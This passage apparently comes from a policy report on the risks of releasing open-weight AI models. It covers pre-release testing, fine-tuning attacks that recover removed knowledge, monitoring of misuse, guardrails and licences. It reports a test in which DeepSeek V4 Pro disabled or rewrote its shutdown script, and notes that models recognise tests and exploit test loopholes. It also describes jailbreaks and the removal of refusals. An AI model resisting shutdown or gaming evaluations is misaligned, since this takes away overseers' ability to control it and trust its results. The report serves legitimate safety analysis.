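Outside experts can take part in this kind of test before release, but how much they can check depends on what the developer gives them. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method under a non-disclosure agreement. At the start, it received a draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from tests of a retrained o4-mini, a different OpenAI model. OpenAI had asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them. METR didn't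 assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

METR paid particular attention to the test on finding errors in laboratory procedures, the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the human expert baseline in earlier testing. The assessment could therefore depend heavily on how well the team had drawn out that skill. At METR's suggestion, OpenAI added training material closer to the test, and it also built a new troubleshooting test, on which o3 scored below the expert level.

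METR's remaining concern was that OpenAI didn't share its internal thresholds for High biological capability or its reasons for choosing them. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed the thresholds in advance. It publicly described the decision as holistic. Outsiders can see the scores, but they can't check what score would have stopped the release. Publishing the weights didn't cause this problem, since OpenAI could have published its thresholds too. METR asked it to do so in future.

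Some secrecy is easier to defend. Wallace and colleagues only outlined their training method and kept the retrained weights private, to avoid giving attackers instructions or a ready-made model. A developer of open models has to weigh disclosure against this risk in its public reports, because people who read about a successful attack can download the model and try the attack themselves.

### Modifying a model and prompting it

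Che and colleagues compared tests that modify a model with ordinary tests that only vary the prompt. They applied eight methods meant to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Including one model that other researchers had published, they had 65 versions. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompting attacks and six attacks that changed the model's weights or internal calculations.

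The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. One of the most successful methods for making a model forget lowered the score to 26%, close to random guessing. The best prompting attack raised the score only to 28%, so an evaluator using prompts alone would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack that modified the model raised the score to 66%.

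On 64 of the 65 versions, the more effective of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompting attack. It did so on 60 of the 65 when Che and colleagues compared it with private prompting attacks from the UK AI Security Institute. The fine-tuning used no more than 128 examples, adjusted the weights no more than 16 times, and needed less computation than the leading prompting attacks.

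All 65 versions came from one small model, and researchers had deliberately suppressed knowledge in each, so the numbers may not carry over to a large model with ordinary safety training. Fine-tuning also can't restore an ability the model never had, which may be why it did so little for gpt-oss in cybersecurity. The basic case for modification tests of open-weight models doesn't depend on these numbers, though, because anyone who downloads such a model can modify it, and a test that leaves this out omits one of the most likely forms of attack.

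### Matching the test to the release

Few developers can afford to run a test like OpenAI's on every model. Casper and colleagues note that the computing power needed for fine-tuning makes modification tests especially hard to run across the thousands of models now in circulation. The results are also hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that evaluators have had no standard way to measure resistance to modification. It offers a common set of attacks and measurements and applies them to 21 open-weight models. Without a standard, a developer can choose weak attacks and truthfully report a reassuring result.

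In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should fit their evaluations to the risks of open release instead of borrowing methods designed for closed models. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the approaches they proposed, and most met none. So developers of open models can test thoroughly before release, but most have not done so to this standard.

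Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how an open model compares with the best closed models. A developer whose model is ahead would do the most intensive testing and bring in outside auditors. One whose model is level would follow standard test procedures, and one whose model is well behind could use a simpler evaluation. This would save small developers a lot of money. But the comparison doesn't measure how much harm a model could do. If the best closed models become very dangerous, a model well behind them could also be dangerous, and it would get the lightest testing.

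### Marginal risk and the problem of accumulation

OpenAI's second question, whether gpt-oss would add much to what open models could already do, is a form of marginal-risk analysis. Kapoor and colleagues developed this approach for open models in 2024 so that analysts would assess how much risk a release adds beyond that from closed models and older technology such as web search. A model that can explain something dangerous may add little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia.

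Their method has six steps. The analyst describes the threat and who might carry it out, estimates how much of that risk exists without open models, and identifies the defences society already has. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences, considers how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those six studies hadn't shown an added risk on their own, though there may still be one.

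The added risk can differ greatly between threats. Kapoor and colleagues judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier to produce and users could get round any restrictions.

The low estimate for software flaws dates from early 2024, when the team knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for this purpose. The team also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the most advanced tools. That lead had shrunk to a few months when AISI measured it in July 2026, so an analyst would now have to redo the calculation.

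The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right way to judge openness. The case for it is strong when an equally capable model is already available for download, because a developer that cancels its own release then prevents very little harm and gives up the benefits. Comparing a model with what people already have also discourages developers and critics from treating every alarming answer as a new threat.

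But the result depends on the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) discusses whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company should count its own earlier models or only its competitors' models. If companies could also count the models they expect competitors to release, each might justify a reckless release by predicting that the others would be reckless. The paper also recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

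Comparing an open model with a closed one can also understate the risk of releasing the open one. Wallace and colleagues used o3 without refusals as a stand-in for what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the hosted version. But an attacker using the hosted version would have to defeat its safeguards and risk losing the account. Even if an open model only matched o3 on every test, its release could add to the risk by offering the same help without those obstacles.

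The most serious objection is that small increases add up. Suppose a developer will accept any release that raises the best open model's score on a biology test by no more than two points. Ten successive releases could pass this check and leave the score twenty points higher. The rule would allow this to continue indefinitely unless the developer also set a fixed limit on the score. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to boiling a frog, because total risk grows across the industry while each company measures only the latest increase.

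Open weights make the problem worse because nobody can withdraw earlier models, so each release permanently raises the baseline for the next. Competitors raise it too. Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 in cyberattack skills only about two months after GLM-5.2 came out. Closed developers use the same reasoning. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework let the company justify deployment by showing that it would add little risk compared with competitors' models.

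Wallace and colleagues raised the objection to their own method, warning that a series of open releases could gradually reach high or critical levels of capability without any single release making a clear jump. They advised developers to consider absolute risk too. OpenAI's first question addressed absolute risk, since the High threshold doesn't change when a competitor publishes a stronger model. Tse and colleagues also want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time.

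A developer that respects a fixed limit may delay the danger only briefly, because a competitor could publish an equally dangerous model the next month. This is a good reason for developers to agree on the same limit, which the Seoul commitments did not get them to do, rather than to have none.

Marginal-risk analysis also doesn't settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues say that their method can't weigh risks against benefits or deal with dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

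### What a test before release can miss

A pre-release test measures what people can do with a model using the methods available at the time. Attackers can keep working on the weights for years after release, with better fine-tuning methods and more data. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated gpt-oss. Their training data was fairly small and left out some important skills, and an attacker might gain more by putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. They found some evidence against this last concern, because OpenAI's o4-mini, which had seen about twice as much biology material, did no better on biology tests than expected from its general ability.

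New tools around the model may matter more, because they can improve its performance without changing the weights. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss only simple access to a browser and a command line. Other researchers had already got better results from models by adding software that tracks progress and passes parts of a task to helper models. In the cybersecurity tests, gpt-oss often failed because it managed its time badly and used tools clumsily. Someone who built better software around it might fix some of those failures after release. Similarly, when one of the open models AISI tested in 2026 stalled partway through a simulated attack, AISI couldn't tell from the record whether the model lacked hacking skill or was just bad at sustaining a long task.

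Companies have already extended open models in this way. Wallace and colleagues wanted to see how much a browser could add to an open model, so they included in their comparisons Perplexity's Deep Research, a commercial search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as Tse and colleagues report, and some exploit loopholes in the tests. A low score may therefore reflect how a model behaves during testing more than what it can do. Researchers are studying fine-tuning as a way to expose abilities that a model holds back. This might help, but it doesn't guarantee that they have found everything.

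Tse and colleagues propose that developers repeat the relevant tests whenever they significantly change a model's training, design, ability to use tools or release method. This would stop a company from relying on an old result for a new model. The proposal works less well for changes that other people make after publication.

The choice of attacker also limits the test. METR noted that OpenAI's study didn't cover a better-resourced group, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrained gpt-oss for its own purposes and then published the result. Zhang argues that many developers never say clearly which attackers they have in mind, and proposes that before testing they specify the attackers' technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Time matters especially for open weights, because an attacker who can't do much with a model today can keep the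 file and wait for better methods.

Even a very thorough test can miss a danger. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but can't prove that one is safe. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic hosts Opus 4.6, so it can act on new evidence after release, but an open-weight developer with the same doubt would have to resolve it before publishing the weights.

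## Watching for misuse after release

In the frameworks that METR compared, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft promised to monitor how people use their deployed models. A host can keep this promise by examining the requests that reach its servers. An open-weight developer has to rely on public traces and reports from other people to monitor downloaded copies.

### How a host finds misuse

Anthropic's web page *Threat Intelligence* describes how a team at the company investigates misuse of its Claude models. Detection tools and enforcement staff look for suspicious activity, and partner organisations and public sources provide more leads. Investigators then study what the user was doing and, where they have enough evidence, work out who it was. Anthropic bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its classifiers (programs that pick out suspicious requests), and sometimes informs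 governments, partners or the public. Most of this work needs a record of requests that investigators can read and compare.

AI companies also have a way to warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and concerning capabilities, and a secure way to share it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives examples of operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a business that produced political propaganda, apparently for paying clients. Anthropic traced it to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The operator used a Claude account to write or rewrite stories for about 70 fake news sites aimed at readers on six continents. It promoted the stories through 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 fake accounts that posted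 comments. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

The operator's requests followed a template, each asking for the same machine-readable format, an exact length, and three or four links to other pages on the site. Sometimes the operator had Claude rewrite one news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Investigators could connect the sites to the account because the operator had registered the domains within ten weeks and run all the sites on shared infrastructure. They couldn't confirm who had paid for the articles, though they found signs that one or more clients had an interest in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

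Anthropic says it disrupted the network early, before it had built a real audience. But the network had already published nearly 9,000 articles and had probably been running for months, since its domains dated from mid-2025.

Threat reports also can't show what share of misuse a host catches. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and it has no way to count the operations it missed. But monitoring does catch a substantial number of real attackers. In a separate analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and these were only the cases with enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques.

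### The same operation on a downloaded model

If LKM Company had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on rented computers, it could have used the same template to produce the same kind of articles. The developer would have received no requests, so its classifiers would have had nothing to flag and its investigators would have had no account to examine. The process fails at detection, and the later steps fail too because they depend on records the developer doesn't have.

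Other people, such as a journalist or a social media company, might still have found the network, because the websites, their shared infrastructure and the accounts on X were all outside Anthropic's systems. The developer might then have read about the network in the news, but it would have had trouble telling whether its own model had written the articles. One risk of open release, according to Tse and colleagues, is that developers can't trace a particular case of misuse back to its source.

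Records are valuable even when someone else detects the misuse. Anthropic learned of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group. Anthropic then reviewed its own data and found that a Russian-speaking user in the capital, Bangui, had been producing daily content for a local radio station. The user had also forged government documents and written staff contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president. Anthropic removed the account and built automatic detection for similar behaviour. If the user had been running a downloaded model, the developer could have received the same tip but would have had no data to review or use to build a detector.

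An open-weight developer also loses the chance to spot misuse early. Social media companies usually see an influence operation once its posts are circulating, whereas an AI host may see the operator planning it. Anthropic describes cyberattackers using PentAGI, a publicly available framework that automates many of the steps of breaking into a system. If someone ran a framework like this privately with a downloaded model, the victim might be the first outsider to notice.

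When information reaches it from elsewhere, an open-weight developer can still warn other companies and use what it learns in its next model.

### What an open-weight developer can still see

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) based the report on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. They divided monitoring into six types, covering whether a system still works, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its wider effects on society.

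Participants and researchers described open-weight models as a barrier to monitoring wider effects. One participant called them "harder to monitor and impossible to retract", and several of the papers attributed the difficulty to decentralised use, which often no single organisation can monitor. Another participant warned that people can fine-tune models to generate child sexual abuse material and that many organisations weren't monitoring for this. NIST did not measure how much use goes unseen or recommend a method for monitoring downloaded models.

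Much of the survey covers problems that hosts also face. Participants said they lacked trusted standards, often didn't know what to measure, and disagreed about who should do the monitoring. A company's promise to "monitor" its model is therefore vague unless the company also explains what it looks for and where.

Tse and colleagues suggest that open-weight developers use indirect signals, such as public derivatives and abuse of similar hosted models. The table lists these and other sources of information, with the share of use each could cover.

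| Source | What the developer can learn | Share of use covered |
|---|---|---|
| Its own hosted version | The same as any other host | All use of that service, but none elsewhere |
| Other companies that host the model | Whatever they agree to report | At most, the use on their services |
| Download counts | How often people fetch the files from sites that keep count | None directly, since a download may serve nobody or thousands of people |
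| Public derivatives | How people have changed the model, and whether they removed its refusals | None directly, and private changes stay hidden |
| Incident reports | Harm that someone noticed and linked to the model | Unknown, and probably small |
| Research papers | Weaknesses and ways the model could be misused | None: they show what is possible |
| Abuse of similar hosted models | Methods that might also work on a downloaded copy | None directly |

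The developer can directly see use of its model only on hosted services, and it can't work out what share of total use that is. Suppose its own service handles a million requests a day. Its logs would look the same whether private copies handled another million, in which case it would see half of all use, or nine million, in which case it would see a tenth.

Download counts don't solve this problem. One company might download a model repeatedly for testing while another downloads it once and uses it to serve thousands of customers. The counts also leave out copies that people pass directly to each other.

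Public derivatives are more useful for learning which dangers are in circulation. Tse and colleagues describe ways of inferring which original model a derivative came from, and a proposal for a searchable map of the models on public sites. A developer could use these to find versions of its model that no longer refuse harmful requests, test them and see how often people download them, but it wouldn't know what people did with them. Some developers also embed hidden marks in the weights to recognise modified copies, but a determined user can defeat these marks, and they only help when the developer has a copy to examine.

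Misuse of hosted models can suggest how people might be misusing downloaded ones. If criminals use Claude to search mobile apps for passwords, the developer of an equally capable open model can reasonably assume that someone is trying the same thing with it. But the developer can't assume that the pattern of misuse is the same. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that findings from Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising how people use Claude, may not apply to AI systems with different abilities and users. The difference in use is likely to be greatest for misuse, because people who want to avoid monitoring have a reason to choose a downloaded model.

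Incident reports can come from anyone, including victims of someone using a private copy of a model. But they depend on someone noticing the harm and discovering which model was involved. Rao and colleagues found complaints that no central body collects reports of serious flaws and that existing incident databases use different criteria. One workshop participant said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. If so, misuse that doesn't make the news would often go unrecorded.

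According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's code of practice requires developers of openly licensed models with systemic risk to track and report serious incidents. An open-weight developer can do this for incidents it hears about. It could hear about more of them by giving the public an easy way to contact it and by asking hosting companies to pass on complaints, but it would still learn much less than it would by monitoring use directly.

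Open release helps outside researchers find flaws, so the developer may hear about some weaknesses sooner. But a paper showing that an attack works in a laboratory isn't evidence that anyone has misused the model that way.

### The New Delhi pledge on usage data

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, AI companies agreed to analyse how people use their systems and publish the results in anonymised, aggregated form, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). The pledge is voluntary. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report* (2026) gives the deadline as the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027.

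Several of the signatories publish weights. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India’s AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability* lists Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, as well as closed developers such as Anthropic. It also lists the Indian company Sarvam AI, which announced two small language models at the summit under restrictive licences. OpenUK reports that Sarvam planned to re-release them as open-weight models the following week.

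The pledge is about economics, not misuse. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes the Indian technology ministry as wanting evidence on jobs, skills and productivity, and on how different sectors are using AI. Statistics are enough for this, so the pledge is easier for an open-weight developer to keep than a promise to catch attackers.

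A developer could comply most simply by publishing figures from its own hosted service. Meta, for example, could report on its app and leave out everyone who downloaded Muse Spark Open. This would probably satisfy the pledge as Nolan describes it, but the figures could be misleading. Organisations often choose open models because they have to keep sensitive data on their own computers or lack a reliable internet connection, as Tse and colleagues note. Others adapt the models to languages that large developers neglect. A ministry interested in how AI is spreading through India's hospitals and villages would want to know about these users, but hosted figures would miss many of them.

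A more thorough developer could ask other hosting companies for totals from their services and survey organisations that run the model themselves. It could also offer an optional reporting tool that sends basic counts, such as requests per day and type of work, but not the requests themselves. Each method has its own bias, since people who agree to report probably differ from those who don't. The developer would need to publish the hosted, surveyed and volunteered figures separately and avoid presenting any of them as total use.

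These methods would do little to detect misuse. A hospital may answer a survey about its work, but someone writing malware has no reason to, and can switch off a reporting tool. A host's published statistics wouldn't reveal an individual dangerous account either, because anonymising and adding up the data removes the details investigators need.

### What hosts can see of their business customers

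Defenders of open release can reply that hosts don't see much either. If a bank uses a hosted model to answer questions from thousands of customers, the host receives every request through the bank's account and may not know who wrote it or what happened to the answer. Tse and colleagues accept that closed developers have only a narrow view of how people use their models. Rao and colleagues cite research that makes a similar point: a developer may not know how people use its model unless the company deploying it monitors that use and shares what it learns.

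Privacy obligations can limit the host further. Rao and colleagues also cite a warning that logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers may prevent sharing too. These obligations mainly restrict sharing, but if a contract also stops the host from keeping or reading requests, the host may know little more about that customer's users than an open-weight developer knows about people running private copies.

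Criminals have exploited the host's limited view. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign using stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. The activist switched between keys so that the malicious requests blended in with the legitimate owners' own. The activist had 42 known targets and got into the internal systems of at least 14. In another case, criminals used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

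So the reply is a good argument against treating a host's promise to monitor as a guarantee, but it doesn't make the two kinds of release equivalent. The activist's requests still went through Anthropic's servers, and the company reconstructed and disrupted the campaign. A host can also ask a business customer to investigate, require it to keep records, or stop serving it if it refuses. If a privacy agreement prevents the host from detecting serious misuse, the host can change the terms for future use, whereas an open-weight developer can set new terms only for its next model.

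## Limits on who uses a model and for what

A host that finds misuse can close the account. Many safety frameworks also promise limits that apply before any misuse, such as checking who customers are or offering a risky feature only to vetted users. Some limits are technical, enforced by software. Others are legal, where a licence or acceptable-use policy forbids a use and the developer has to pursue anyone who ignores it. An open-weight developer loses the technical limits on downloaded copies and keeps only the legal ones, which are much harder to enforce.

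Closed developers' frameworks rely on both technical limits and terms of use. Google DeepMind's user verification and Anthropic's vetting of trusted users are technical limits. Microsoft combines the two by promising to monitor for abuse as its product terms define it.

### Technical limits run on the host's servers

When a request reaches a host, software typically checks the customer's key and looks up the account. It can reject the request if the host has banned the account, or if the customer has reached an hourly rate limit or hasn't passed the identity check for that model. An input filter, often a smaller model trained to recognise dangerous requests, then checks the prompt. If the prompt passes, the main model writes an answer, and an output filter may check it before the user sees it.

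The weights contain only the main model, so someone who runs them on their own computer bypasses the developer's other safeguards, such as filters. A developer can publish its filters too, and a careful company may install them, but a person who wants an answer the filters would block will leave them out.

Losing rate limits matters because attackers can make up for a weak model by trying many times. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI retrained, for example, would have needed hundreds of attempts to do well on professional hacking challenges. A host could notice or slow down a customer who made that many attempts, but on a private machine the only limit is computing time.

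Publishing a model's weights also ends tiered access. A host can give a vetted hospital laboratory one set of filters and an anonymous customer a stricter set, but after publication both can download the same file.

A provider that hosts its model has some control even over customers who modify it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the provider can detect when a customer uses its fine-tuning service to try to remove safeguards, and can revoke the resulting model, but can do neither when people fine-tune downloaded weights.

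Open-weight developers can still check the identity of people who download their models. Hugging Face lets publishers "gate" a model by requiring people to request access. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), researchers removed the refusals from ten open models and gated five of the altered versions, but approved every request automatically. Even a stricter gate would check only the people who download the model from its publisher, and any of them could pass it on, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

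According to Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, Meta gave the model extra safety training so that it would remain safe without the server-side guardrails of Meta's own services. This training is built into the weights, though users can try to remove it.

### How much guardrails changed DeepSeek V4 Pro

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) measured the effect of a host's protections by testing the August version of DeepSeek's flagship open-weight model with and without additional guardrails. It also compared the model with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and its own April version. The tests covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 tests: 16 of capabilities, 13 of behaviour and willingness to assist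 with dangerous uses, and 7 of resistance to attack.

DeepSeek paid for the evaluation, but the two organisations agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no part in designing the tests or approving the findings. Concordia AI also wrote its framework for open-weight models with Z.ai, a competitor of DeepSeek and the developer of GLM 5.3.

The result that drew the most attention came from a shutdown test. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the model worked in an environment containing a script that would switch it off once it finished a task. The model disabled the script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. In one case, it rewrote the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and kept working.

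Guardrails therefore prevented about 70% of the tampering in this test. But the figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the model showed signs of recognising the test in 80% of the unguarded runs, and Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting such results. Its public summary also omits the number of cases, as Faisal notes, so its readers can't judge how precise the percentages are. The behaviour had come up before. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese AI-safety group had found DeepSeek's latest model able to disable software meant to shut it down.

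The evaluation's jailbreak results are more relevant to limits on users. When testers kept adapting their prompts to get round the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved its scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The summary doesn't pair the loss and gain for each type of risk, so it doesn't show how much of each loss the guardrails recovered. But even the smallest gain is substantial, and a downloaded copy run without guardrails doesn't get it.

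The evaluation probably understates the difference between hosted and downloaded copies. Concordia AI tested the model through an interface, without access to its weights, so the unguarded results come from the model as DeepSeek trained it, whereas someone who downloads the weights can also retrain it. But the model was less capable of dangerous tasks than the best open and closed models in all five areas, which limits the harm that missing guardrails could do.

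DeepSeek has since accepted that the two kinds of release need separate decisions. Under a policy it published on 3 December, it will test models without their external guardrails before releasing the weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

### Three licences

A licence sets the conditions on which a developer lets other people use its weights. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets people use, change and sell the material for any purpose if they keep the copyright notice. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 requires users to follow a separate acceptable-use policy. Muse Spark Open has a new licence with what Meta calls "limited commercial terms".

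| | MIT (DeepSeek) | Llama 3.2 | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | None | Those in Meta's acceptable-use policy | Include military and critical-infrastructure uses |
| Who needs separate permission | Nobody | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out | Companies that sell it as a hosted service and have passed $20 million in revenue over 12 months |
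| Required notice | Copyright and licence text | Notice of the licence and Meta's copyright | A "Built with Muse Spark Open" label on products |

The Muse column is based on Riley's account. Developers who adapt the model or include it in their own software pay nothing. The revenue threshold applies only to companies selling access to the model, so it is apparently meant mainly to stop large hosts from profiting without a deal with Meta.

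DeepSeek's early releases also had a custom licence that limited what people could do with them, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. The MIT licence is more common among open-weight developers than Meta's approach. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 models had permissive licences, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, doesn't approve licences that discriminate between fields of use. A developer that wants its licence approved therefore can't forbid military use, for example.

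Some developers reject restrictions because they doubt that restrictions work. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) justifies releasing the Japanese LLM-jp-4 models under Apache 2.0 partly on the grounds that people who intend to misuse a model may ignore its licence, while restrictions can hinder responsible users. The report distinguishes what the licence permits from what users ought to do, and the developers still expect users to consider the risks.

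Other developers restrict use. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) cites a finding that the share of models under licences with behavioural clauses rose from almost zero to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. Many of these licences are Responsible AI Licenses, which combine broad permission to copy and modify a model with a list of forbidden uses. According to CEPA, the list usually has about 13 provisions.

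### What enforcement needs

To enforce a ban on some use, a developer has to know that someone is breaking it. The developer does not receive the requests people make to private copies of its model, so it relies largely on reports from others. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* provides an email address where anyone can report violations or unlicensed use. Such reports might expose a company that advertises a forbidden product, but probably not a small group using the model in private.

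The developer then has to identify the person responsible. A host may have payment details and a record of where requests came from. An open-weight developer may have only a username on a model-sharing site, or nothing if the person got the file from someone else.

To enforce its licence, the developer also needs a court with power over the person who broke it. A California court order is of little use against someone whose home and money are in a country that won't enforce it. Geographic limits in a licence are also easy to get around. Meta's Llama 4 terms withhold the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people and companies based in the European Union, though not from users of products that contain them. Someone in Paris could still get the files from a person elsewhere.

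Finally, the court needs a useful remedy. It can award damages or order a company to stop, but a developer that gives its model away may struggle to show that it lost money, and an order doesn't delete copies the defendant has already passed on. It is also unclear whether copyright covers model weights. If it doesn't, the developer may have to rely on contract, and someone who got a copy from a stranger could argue that they never agreed to one.

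A host can usually suspend an account without going to court. It can act as soon as it has good evidence and leave the customer to complain afterwards.

*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models themselves. Members noted that the commercial limits in restrictive licences rarely affect them, because the limits are far above what an individual or a typical business would earn. Some also thought that companies released weights partly to make regulation harder, since "enforcement becomes pointless" once a model is in circulation.

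### Use restrictions in derivatives

The conditions on a model also tend to disappear from view as people modify and republish it. A fine-tuned model keeps the original's abilities automatically, but its publisher has to restate the licence. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the conditions disappear.

Researchers collected records of 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. They used tags, model descriptions and repository names to identify 1,033,781 links between a model and another model made from it. They then used a program to search licence texts for language that prohibits harmful uses. On 200 licences that a language model and a human annotator had also classified, 96% of the licences the program flagged contained such restrictions, and the program found 91% of the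 licences that contained them.

The dataset contained 1,916 original models with ethical-use restrictions and 133,812 descendants within ten steps of them. A fine-tuned copy of an original is one step away, and a compressed version of that copy is two steps away.

Visible restrictions had a half-life of 1.31 steps. If all models started with a visible restriction and the share fell at that rate, about 59% would still show one after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Visible restrictions fell sharply among Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, though at different rates.

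Xu and colleagues also measured how often public records showed whether restrictions applied to a derivative. The records were clear enough for 38% of derivatives at the first step, more than half at some points between the second and fourth steps, 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because from there on, at least 80% of derivatives lack clear enough records. This label makes the problem sound more distant than it is, since the records were already inadequate for 62% of direct derivatives.

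Missing records were the main cause. Some people also replaced a restrictive licence with a permissive one, but this was fairly rare among the merged models that the team examined. When people combined restricted and unrestricted models, 6.6% of the merged models had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all the original models with known terms were restricted.

The study covers only what the public can see on one website at one time. It excluded repositories that restrict access, so it may have missed some of the more careful publishers. A restriction can also remain legally binding when later copies omit it. But it is then harder to enforce, because a person who downloads a third-generation copy may not know that the original had conditions, and the developer will have trouble proving that the person knew.

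Better record-keeping could help. In simulations, Xu and colleagues tested a rule under which models without clear licence information would copy the terms of the models they came from. The rule made little difference until the platform applied it to nearly all the unclear cases, because many of these models had no ancestor with known terms. Requiring every model to have a definite licence, with a restrictive default, worked better. When the platform enforced this for 75% of the unclear cases, the horizon moved from seven steps to about 20 on average. Honest users would then know which rules apply, but the requirement would not stop people who ignore them.

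### Llama and the Chinese military

Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, including some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early Llama model to build a military tool called ChatBIT. In a June 2024 paper, they described it as a way to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and violated its acceptable-use policy.

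This breach was unusually easy to detect and trace because the researchers had published their work under their own names. Meta still had no practical way to stop it. Meta would have needed a Chinese court to rule against a Chinese military institution, or an American court order that the institution had some reason to obey. The company could withdraw its permission and, if the researchers had posted ChatBIT on a public site, ask the site to remove it. Neither step would affect a copy on the institution's own computers.

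If the researchers had used a model hosted by Meta, the company could have cut off their access when it learned of the project. They might have returned under a false name, but they would have had to keep evading Meta to go on using the model.

Meta played down the importance of a single, outdated model. That may be fair, since an early Llama model was a modest basis for a military system even in 2024. But the same obstacles would apply to Muse Spark Open, a far more capable model whose licence also forbids military use. If the researchers had chosen a model under the MIT licence, they wouldn't have broken any condition on its use.

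### Where licences work

Licences do influence organisations that can be identified and located and have something to lose. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, treats the licence as the first legal issue to check before using an open-weight model. It lists terms a company may find, including commercial limits, acceptable-use rules, branding requirements and bans on training competing models. A bank or software company that follows this advice may decide against a forbidden use without the developer contacting it.

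Commercial terms are the easiest to enforce. A company with 700 million monthly users can't hide, and one selling access to Muse Spark Open has to advertise the service. Both have lawyers and assets. The people safety terms are meant to stop are often anonymous, abroad or indifferent to being sued.

Meta could still use commercial terms to promote safety. Large hosts need a separate agreement with Meta to sell access to Muse Spark Open, and that agreement could require filters, identity checks or reports of abuse. This would restore some technical limits for the hosts' customers, though a customer could avoid them by moving to a host below the revenue threshold or downloading the model.

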